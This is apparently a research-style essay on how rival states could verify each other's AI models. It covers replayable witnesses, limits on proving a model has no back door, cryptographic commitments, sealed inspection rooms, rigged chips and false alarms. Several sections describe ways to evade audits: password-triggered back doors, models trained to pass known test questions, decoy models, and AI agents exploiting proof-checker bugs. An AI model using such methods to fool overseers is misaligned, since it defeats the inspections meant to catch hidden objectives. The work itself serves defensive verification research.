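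*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the whole proof as a 61.6-gigabyte file. One checker accepted it in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes on 80. Langley (2026) writes in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, all that matters in theory is that a proof exists. An AI that wanted to fool mathematicians would therefore need a wrong statement or a faulty checker.

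Wrong statements are easy to write. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. OpenAI recently released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results. In about 38 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did.

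Checkers can be faulty too. De Moura, who created Lean, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents have found vulnerabilities in its kernel. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so a false proof would have to get past all of them. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is consistent. Breitner developed it with an AI model, as he describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He says some people worried that AI agents would exploit kernel bugs instead of finding real proofs, but he has not seen one try without being asked to. Two rivals could each write their own checker and accept only what passes both.

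### An accusation that anyone can replay

For a neural network, the nearest thing to a checkable proof is a witness, a piece of evidence that others can test. For example, one AuditBench model praises only Anthropic researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues found lines such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems" among the user messages it generated. Anyone who can run the model can put that line in front of a research proposal, then change the company's name and compare the replies. This test doesn't depend on who built the investigator that found the line, or on whether the investigator understood why the line worked.

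The comparison can be simple enough for two governments to agree on. Suppose the checker takes ten research proposals that the investigator has never used. It asks the model to mark each one out of 100 twice, once as the work of an Anthropic researcher and once as the work of someone at another company. It confirms the accusation only if the Anthropic version gets the higher mark all ten times. If the employer makes no difference to the marks, the chance of that is at most

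(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

AuditBench's investigators each made ten guesses. If the checker tested ten false guesses this way, the chance that it would confirm any of them is at most about 1%. The proposals have to be new, because an investigator that could choose them might search until it found ten that supported a false guess by chance.

A can't train its model to behave better during an exact replay than it did in the original run, because the same weights, input and random numbers give the same output if the arithmetic is reproducible. A could substitute a different model, but a checksum would expose that.

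But a witness shows what a model does, and B wants to know what the model aims to do. A determined search can probably find a prompt that makes a harmless model misbehave, if only by telling it to. Models are also sensitive to trivial changes. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) found that replacing one word with a synonym changed a language model's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. One strange reply to a contrived prompt is therefore weak evidence of a model's aims. The agreement would have to exclude prompts that request the forbidden behaviour and require the effect to persist when the prompt is reworded. It would also have to define that behaviour, and a definition of "favours A's interests" could easily become as hard to check as those 5,600 lines.

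Descriptions of a model's internals are less reliable evidence than its behaviour. Ladner and Althoff examined the features that sparse autoencoders and similar tools find in activations. In one example, a small change of wording switched a sentence's strongest features from ones about cultivating a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. In GPT-2, an early language model, changing one word left only 8 or 9 of the 20 strongest features in place at the worst-affected layer. If B alleged that a certain feature was active, A could often make that feature disappear by rephrasing the prompt.

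### Why an acquittal is harder

Suppose a network f may receive any input from a permitted set, and some of its possible outputs are unsafe. In the problem that Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) set out in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a verifier must answer "No" if there is

a permitted input x for which f(x) is unsafe,

and "Yes" otherwise. A single x is enough to prove a "No", and checking it takes one run of the network. A "Yes" has to cover every permitted input. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰³ prompts of just 20 tokens, so nobody can try them all.

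Random testing gives a weaker kind of assurance. If n random prompts produce no violation, B can be 95% confident that the violation rate on such prompts is below about 3/n, so three million clean tests would put the rate below about one in a million. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, notes in *Competing with sampling* that random testing is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare. A deliberate trigger can be much rarer than an accident. If A's model misbehaves only after a password of five random tokens, B would need to try about 10²⁶ random five-token sequences to expect to hit it once.

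The checker can fully verify that the model lacks some behaviour when the claim covers a short list of prompts. For example, it could test the model on 100 policy questions about each of 195 countries (19,500 prompts) and confirm that those answers favour no country. A could then evade the check just by confining the bias to a question that isn't on the list.

Separating search from checking protects A from false accusations much better than it protects B from false acquittals. A false report of a violation fails the replay, but an interpreter that omits a violation it found looks the same as one that found nothing.

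B still gains a good deal, because A can let B supply its own interpreter if the checker must confirm every accusation. In the first example, B thought there was a 50% chance that A had rigged the broad tool, which caught 90% of violations when it wasn't rigged. Suppose B's tool finds a replayable witness for 90 of the 100 violating models in a group of 1,000, and the checker wrongly confirms an accusation against 1% of the 900 compliant ones.

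| | Broad tool, possibly rigged by A | B's own broad tool, with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of guilt after a pass | 6.0% | 1.1% |
| Chance of guilt after an alarm | 50% | 91% |

The 91% depends mainly on a test that both sides can repeat, while the 1.1% depends on B's confidence that its tool catches 90% of violations, including those in models that A has trained to evade it. The 1.1% also depends on the assumption that the tool produces a witness for every violation it recognises, but an activation oracle might correctly report that a model favours some country without producing any prompt that shows it.

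### Proofs about every input

A proof that covers all inputs would be a stronger way to clear a model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to derive such proofs from an understanding of how a network works. They trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer and about 8,300 parameters. They found that the weight these networks give a number grows about 3.4 times with each increase of 1, and that the networks then copy the number with the most weight.

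They turned this explanation into programs that read a network's weights and calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Wherever the explanation is incomplete, the program uses the worst case. A poor explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, so B could accept an explanation from A without trusting A. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a general test of explanations, in which a verifier program takes the weights and an explanation and returns the best guarantee it can.

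The guarantees get weaker as the proofs get shorter. These are averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement that tracks shared causes | 2 million | 34.9% |
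| Use a cruder estimate of the errors in one path | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The main difficulty is that a proof can add up worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another adds 10 − y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 10. But each part's worst case is 0, so a proof that ignores their shared dependence on y can guarantee only a total of at least 0. Gross and colleagues found that small errors, which mostly cancelled out in the real network, compounded in the proof until its guarantee was worthless.

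Even 95.3% does not rule out a back door, because it leaves nearly 790,000 inputs on which the network might do anything, and a back door needs only one. The proof that tries every input leaves no inputs unchecked, but it is impossible for a language model.

More recent work covers larger networks but proves less about them. Hadad and colleagues searched image-recognition networks for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Their method runs the circuit and the full network side by side on the same input, and a verifier bounds how much they can differ. This can prove that the circuit matches the network for every image within a small distance of a chosen one. Circuits found by the usual sampling methods could fail after even infinitesimal changes to the image.

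Ladner and Althoff obtained what they believe are the first formal guarantees for interpretability tools on large language models. They worked mainly with GPT-2, whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters, and also tested models with up to about 2 billion. Their verifier calculates an upper limit on how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can be from the real activations when someone replaces words with synonyms. Retraining the autoencoder for this test reduced the certified error at one layer by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee only that 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features would remain among the strongest.

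Each guarantee covers only one layer, around a particular sentence, and the verifiers can't yet handle a whole model. Ladner and Althoff also warn that an autoencoder can be faithful and still have no feature for something unsafe. B would then have a proof that the tool reads the activations accurately, but the tool couldn't describe the violation.

### Estimates in place of proofs

ARC instead aims for good estimates of how often a network misbehaves. Its proposed estimator would take as input the network's weights and an explanation of their structure, which could be as large as the network and unintelligible to people. In ARC's example, a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Knowing this structure, someone could estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million samples in all, and multiply them to get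 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

ARC suggests building the explanation alongside the network during training, which would take roughly as many resources as the training itself, so A would have to supply it. To guard against explanations that simply state the desired answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on randomly chosen questions about the network. That requirement may not be enough if A leaves something out on purpose.

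ARC's own account of how the estimator should behave shows that an incomplete explanation can hide a failure. Suppose the explanation implies that a network's average output is 0 and contains little else, but the estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. It should still estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 cases to the rest. If an output of 1 meant a catastrophe, the estimate would be almost zero for a network that might fail every time. B would notice such a large omission by sampling, but not one that concealed a rare trigger. Gross and colleagues' programs avoid this problem by using worst-case bounds for whatever the explanation leaves out.

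The method is also at an early stage. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the research, reports that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling at estimating rare behaviour. The team has since moved to simpler networks with random weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC describes a way to estimate the average output of these networks more accurately than sampling does, without running them. The underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), covers untrained networks, which have no learned objective to hide.

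Trained networks are much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. Another, with 432 parameters, finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has put substantial effort into it and would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate that accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. The AuditBench models are about 160 million times larger than this network. For now, B has to treat a clean result as meaning only that the search found nothing.

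### Replaying the witness in secret

A may object to handing over a witness even when the accusation is true, because the model's reply could reveal a military capability or a training method. The prompt can also leak secrets. If B's interpreter has read A's weights and can phrase a trigger in a million equally effective ways, its choice of wording can carry about 20 bits of information, and a 50-token prompt can carry up to 860 bits.

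The remedy is to keep the witness inside the sealed system, where the checker replays it and releases only whether the forbidden behaviour appeared. One combined verdict on all the interpreter's hypotheses would still leak at most one bit. B again receives only a verdict, but it now comes from a test whose every step B has read, so B no longer has to trust a neural network's output.

An accused host needs more than a verdict to defend itself. The system could show the witness to A alone and give B a padded hash of it, so that A couldn't later claim that a different prompt was the witness. A could then argue that the prompt was unfair, or agree to publish it if it contained nothing sensitive. But A would also learn something about how B's interpreter searches, and could train its model to behave well on that prompt while leaving the objective in place.

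### Where the search would run

The search that found the Anthropic trigger didn't need access to activations or weights, only the ability to make the model write the user's side of the conversation. B could run such a search from home over a network, but the replies would quickly use up its query budget.

The search therefore has to happen inside the sealed system, next to A's model. There the interpreter could also read activations and weights, so it could use activation oracles and other tools that an outside search can't use. A would not have to understand the interpreter, but it would have to be sure that only the checker's verdict gets out and that the two sides erase the interpreter's memory afterwards. B's best interpreter might be among its most valuable AI systems, so B would have to be sure that A can't copy it. Neither side's data centre would suit both, so they would probably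 need one that they guard together.

The interpreter might also attack the checker. The Lean communities guarded against this by checking the Riemann proof as an inert file, which any malicious code in the original could not affect. In an inspection, the interpreter and the checker could run on separate machines, connected by a one-way link that carries only plain text up to a fixed length. The checker would pass that text to A's model as a prompt and never run it as a program.

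A simple checker can still need a large computer. The Xena post reports that its author's own machine ran out of memory when Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He could compile the proof only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An inspection checker has to run all of A's model, so B can't replay the witness on its own computers unless A hands over the weights.

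## What must the two sides still trust when the tool is as narrow as it can be?

Suppose the two sides settle on the narrowest tool described so far, a linear probe that both can recompute and that answers one agreed question with yes or no. B then has little reason to doubt the probe itself. But the probe only does arithmetic on the activations it receives, so making it narrower can't assure B that those activations come from a model A actually uses, that the chips didn't alter them, or that A didn't train the model in advance to pass the test.

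### Tying the inspected model to the one in use

A could present a harmless model for inspection and run a different one the next day. To make such a switch detectable, A can give B a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the model:

com = Commit(m; ρ),

where m is the model and ρ is a random number that A keeps secret. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, set out the two properties B and A need. The string must be hiding, so that B learns nothing about the model from it, and binding, so that A can't feasibly find a second model that fits the same string. A hash of the weights will do if it includes ρ, which does the same job as the random padding on the punched cards for warheads.

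The commitment has to cover more than the weights. Scher and Thiergart say that an evaluation is authentic only if the code is also the same as in deployment. Otherwise the code could pass safety-related questions to a safer model, to use an example from Baker and colleagues. If A runs its model as an agent, the surrounding software that supplies tools and instructions matters too. A has to make a new commitment whenever it updates any of this, so a developer that updates its model every few weeks would soon be using one that nobody had inspected.

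When A loads the model, a computer inside the sealed system can recompute the string, so B knows that the inspected model is the committed one. Confirming that A's data centres run that model is harder. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the server that runs a secret model computes a checksum of the weights it has loaded and includes it in a report that the hardware authenticates. B can read the server's code, which is public, but still has to trust the hardware.

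Another option is to check the answers that A's users receive. Under *IMMACULATE* (2026), a provider publishes a hash of its model at deployment. With every answer, it also commits to the scores from which the model chose each token. Auditors later check a random sample of answers against the published hash. This requires storing only about a kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models.

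Such checks can also falsely accuse an honest provider, because the same model may behave slightly differently after a permitted change in how the provider runs it. *CertClaim* (2026) reports that existing audits either make false accusations in such cases or miss models derived from the claimed one. It proposes that the provider's claim list every authorised configuration. The auditor then accuses the provider only if none of those configurations explains the evidence, which keeps the false-accusation rate below a level chosen beforehand.

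In 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a draft design for states that trust each other far less than a customer trusts a cloud company. The design, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes placing taps on the network cables of A's AI servers. The taps hash all the traffic and send B only the hashes, while A keeps the data. Later, B picks some hashes at random, and A must supply the matching data to a sealed room in its own data centre. Computers there rerun the declared model on the recorded inputs and check that it produces the recorded outputs.

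If A used a different model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, whatever the size of the data centre. But if A used that model for only one conversation in ten million, B would almost certainly miss it.

Cankaya describes the design as a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. Many of its parts exist as commercial products or prototypes, but engineers have not yet tested them together against a determined state. The taps also cover only the data centres that B knows about. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking declared computing and ruling out undeclared computing as separate tasks, and warn that a cheat will choose whichever check is easier to evade. To find hidden data centres, they suggest tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, interviewing staff and using national intelligence.

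Their methods are meant for activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous even at a smaller scale. So B might have excellent evidence about the model that serves A's public and very little about a copy that serves A's intelligence service.

### Chips that neither side accepts from the other

The 1970s processor in Kütt and Glaser's warhead detector could do the arithmetic for one linear probe in under a minute. But the probe's inputs are activations, which come from running A's entire model on modern AI chips. B therefore has to worry about the same chips even if the interpreter is simpler.

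Baker and colleagues list reasons for either side to reject the other's chips. The companies that design and make them may answer to the rival government. Manufacturers have often put speed ahead of security, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that were discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware security features. Many flaws can't be fixed once a chip leaves the factory. In the paper's illustration, replacing four million high-end AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

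Inspectors could strip sample chips layer by layer and photograph them with electron microscopes. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, and the inspectors would still have to work out whether the circuit in the photographs did anything its designers had not disclosed. Cankaya cites researchers who created a hidden flaw by changing only the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. They added no components and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the flaw. Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, citing work that suggests careful scanning can find some kinds of hidden analog circuit. Cankaya would have each state distrust every chip it did not make, even after inspecting it.

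The design avoids the disagreement by having A, B and a third party each put their own computers in the sealed room, so the two sides never have to share a processor. Optical splitters, which at their simplest are glass fibres fused together, send all three the same data. The computers do the same calculation, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. To falsify a result, A would have to corrupt B's computer as well as its own.

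B's computer handles A's weights in that room, so A needs to control what that computer sends out. Everything it transmits passes through A's equipment, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at times B's computer can't choose. This removes any message hidden in the light itself or in its timing. B receives a copy of the outgoing signal to check that A has not changed the answer. Each side must still trust its own chips, some glass, the walls, the wiring and the guards.

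A country that can't make fast AI chips also has to worry that the foreign ones it uses may be rigged. Cankaya suggests that it do the heavy calculation on foreign chips without giving them the result A has claimed, then compare the two results on a small processor of its own, so that a rigged chip can't simply repeat the expected answer. This would not help if A had rigged both machines beforehand to make the same false change whenever they ran A's model.

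Either side could also abuse the rule that the computers must agree. B could make its computer give a wrong answer, and the missing result would itself convey one bit to B. A could do the same to block an embarrassing result. The two sides would therefore need a cap on mismatches. Accidental ones should be rare, because Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about thirty random memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. A second mismatch in the same inspection would be hard to explain as an accident.

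### A test the host can rehearse

*Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* reports that models prepared against an audit can mislead it. The defence is to make A commit to its model before the questions are drawn.

Luck and colleagues call this order "commit-sample-prove" and show that a provider can cheat when it isn't followed. In their experiments with simple models, a provider that already knew the test data could pass with a model that scored over 99% on the test but under 30% on new data from the same source. Of nine published certification schemes they examined, six were at least partly open to this kind of cheating. The cryptography in those schemes was sound and proved that the committed model had passed the test, but passing was no longer good evidence of how the model would perform on new data.

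When the test data are fresh, there is a guarantee. Suppose the agreement allows a model to misbehave in at most a fraction t of cases, and the auditor passes it if the measured fraction in n random cases is no more than t + δ, where δ is a margin for chance. Then a model whose true rate is above t + 2δ passes with probability at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, the formula gives about 0.07%. With 20 cases, it gives a number above 1, which guarantees nothing. An inspection that asks 20 questions therefore needs many versions of each. If a computer draws 500 random wordings per question, it gets 10,000 cases and can still release a single bit for each question. The guarantee is about average behaviour, so it doesn't rule out a rare trigger.

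The reply is much weaker if A knows the pool of questions. A will insist on seeing the pool, since it has to check that no question is designed to extract secrets. Drawing 20 questions at random from 200 then prevents A from preparing for just those 20, but A can prepare for all 200. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses public test data or reuses data that the model's owner has largely seen.

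The problem is even worse with a linear probe. B can trust the probe because anyone with the questions, the training recipe and A's weights can reproduce it. A has all three, so it can run the whole inspection privately and wait to commit until its model passes.

Random wordings make it harder for A to prepare its model for exact phrases, but A still knows the subjects of the questions. B could add questions that it reveals only after the commitment, though A would have to check them quickly for leaks and might reject some. Preparing a model also usually takes people, who could report the violation. Baker and colleagues propose that all relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors, for the same length of time, so that someone who reports a violation doesn't stand out. OpenAI named 85 core contributors to GPT-4 and Google 712 to Gemini. A secret effort could involve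 far fewer people, especially now that AI does much of the engineering.

### One inspection from start to finish

The steps fit together as follows. The numbers are only illustrative, and the procedure combines proposals that nobody has tried as a whole.

A and B write and agree on 200 questions. Each question is whether A's model, while advising on a particular subject, has activations like those it has when told to deceive. Every question comes with labelled training statements and a template for generating 500 wordings. A could steer the list away from subjects on which its model would fail, and B could include questions whose answers would reveal military abilities. Either side can spot a bad question by reading the list, but neither can spot a missing one, so B has to trust that at least some of the 200 would expose a forbidden objective.

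The two sides jointly write the program that trains the probes, then each rehearses on an open model using its own computers. Because a linear probe has a single best solution, their results should match apart from rounding, and a larger difference would show that someone had changed the program or the data. The real training has to wait until A has committed to its model, since a probe works only on the model it was trained on. Both sides still have to trust the labels and the wording of the instructions, because matching results don't verify either.

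**Certifying ten copies.** The two sides build ten copies of a small device, the reader, which will compare the activations from each side's computers, train the probes, apply them and light up to 20 lamps. The copies must not contain any probes yet, because B will take one home and the agreement allows B only 20 bits derived from A's model. Twenty probes, with 3,585 parameters of 16 bits each, would give B about 1.1 million.

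A examines all ten copies in private and could tamper with some of them. B then randomly chooses one to run and another to dissect. If A has rigged k copies, the chance that B runs a rigged one and dissects a sound one is

(k / 10) × ((10 − k) / 9).

A does best by rigging five of the ten copies, which gives it a 28% chance of success but a 50% chance that B takes home a rigged copy. If B dissects all nine copies that it doesn't run, A's best chance falls to 10%. These figures assume that B would recognise any tampering it saw. B also has to trust the design that all ten copies share.

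**Committing to the model.** A gives B one string that covers the weights, the code and the surrounding software. A could commit to a decoy and use another model for its real work. Random checks of A's ordinary traffic would probably reveal this if the other model handled a noticeable share of A's work in known data centres. B has to trust its intelligence services to detect a smaller share, or work done in data centres it doesn't know about.

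To draw the 20 questions, the two sides generate a random number together, using the coin-flipping protocol described earlier, in which a refusal to finish counts as a breach. The draw can't show how well A has prepared for the pool.

Suppose that, after all A's preparations, 6 of the 200 questions would still expose its model. The draw includes at least one of them 47% of the time. Asking all 200 would include all six but release 200 bits. If each probe raised a false alarm on 1% of innocent models, an innocent host asked all 200 would face two false alarms on average.

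**Running one copy.** A's and B's computers each load the model in the sealed room, confirm that it matches the commitment, and run it on the training statements and the 10,000 test cases. Both send the activations to the chosen reader, which stops if the two sets differ. A can't feed the reader false activations unless B's computers produce the same ones, so B has to trust its own chips. B's computers hold A's weights, so A has to trust the walls and the guards to let nothing out of the room except the light from the lamps.

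The lamps release only 20 bits to B, even if B has rigged its equipment. A's computers have calculated the same 20 answers, so A would notice if a lamp were wrong. A still has to trust its earlier judgement that the questions were harmless.

B takes a second copy of the reader to its own laboratory to examine it. The examination could take months, and the inspection's result is provisional until it ends. The copy that ran the inspection stays with A because its memory held activations from A's model. B never opens that copy, so it has to trust that it was the same as the one in the laboratory.

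### When an innocent model sets off an alarm

With a 1% false-alarm rate per question, 18% of innocent models would set off at least one alarm in a set of 20 questions. Over a year of quarterly inspections, an innocent host would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. The two governments should therefore expect false alarms and decide how to handle them before the first inspection.

Suppose again that B thinks there is a 10% chance that A's model has a forbidden objective, so that 100 of 1,000 such models would have one. Suppose also that the six revealing questions always raise an alarm on a model with a forbidden objective, and that false alarms are independent.

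| Alarms in 20 questions | Guilty models | Innocent models | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 736 | 5.5% |
| One | 39 | 149 | 21% |
| Two or more | 18 | 15 | 55% |

After a single alarm, A's model is still much more likely to be innocent than guilty. Two alarms only bring the odds close to even, and in practice alarms would probably cluster, because probes trained in similar ways on the same model tend to make similar mistakes.

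The easiest response is to repeat the question with 500 new wordings. If the first alarm was bad luck, it will recur only 1% of the time, so a second alarm would raise the chance of guilt from 21% to about 95%. But a false alarm can have a lasting cause. If the probe reacts to role-play as well as deception, and A's model treats the question as role-play, the alarm will recur every time. When all false alarms are of this kind, a repeat alarm leaves the chance of guilt at 21%. A could try to demonstrate the cause by showing, in the sealed room, that the probe also reacts to plainly harmless stories. B could search there for a prompt that makes the model misbehave, and let both sides replay whatever it finds.

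If that doesn't settle the matter, Baker and colleagues suggest stronger steps. B can ask A for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious area more closely, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, B can demand that A switch off some of its computing clusters during the investigation. Each step makes A reveal more secrets or spend more money, even though A may be innocent.

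Both sides also have reasons to misuse false alarms. B gets a closer look at A's model after each one, so it has reason to argue for sensitive thresholds. A guilty host benefits from a long record of false alarms, because it can dismiss a real one as another malfunction. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheat can always blame a fault, and that the agreement will collapse if B treats every fault as cheating. The draft calls for an agreed procedure for deciding whether each anomaly came from error or malice, but does not specify one.

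A and B could at least cap the number of extra bits B may request after each alarm at, say, 10. That would stop B from turning a false alarm into an open-ended search. But some investigations would then end without an answer, leaving an innocent host under suspicion.
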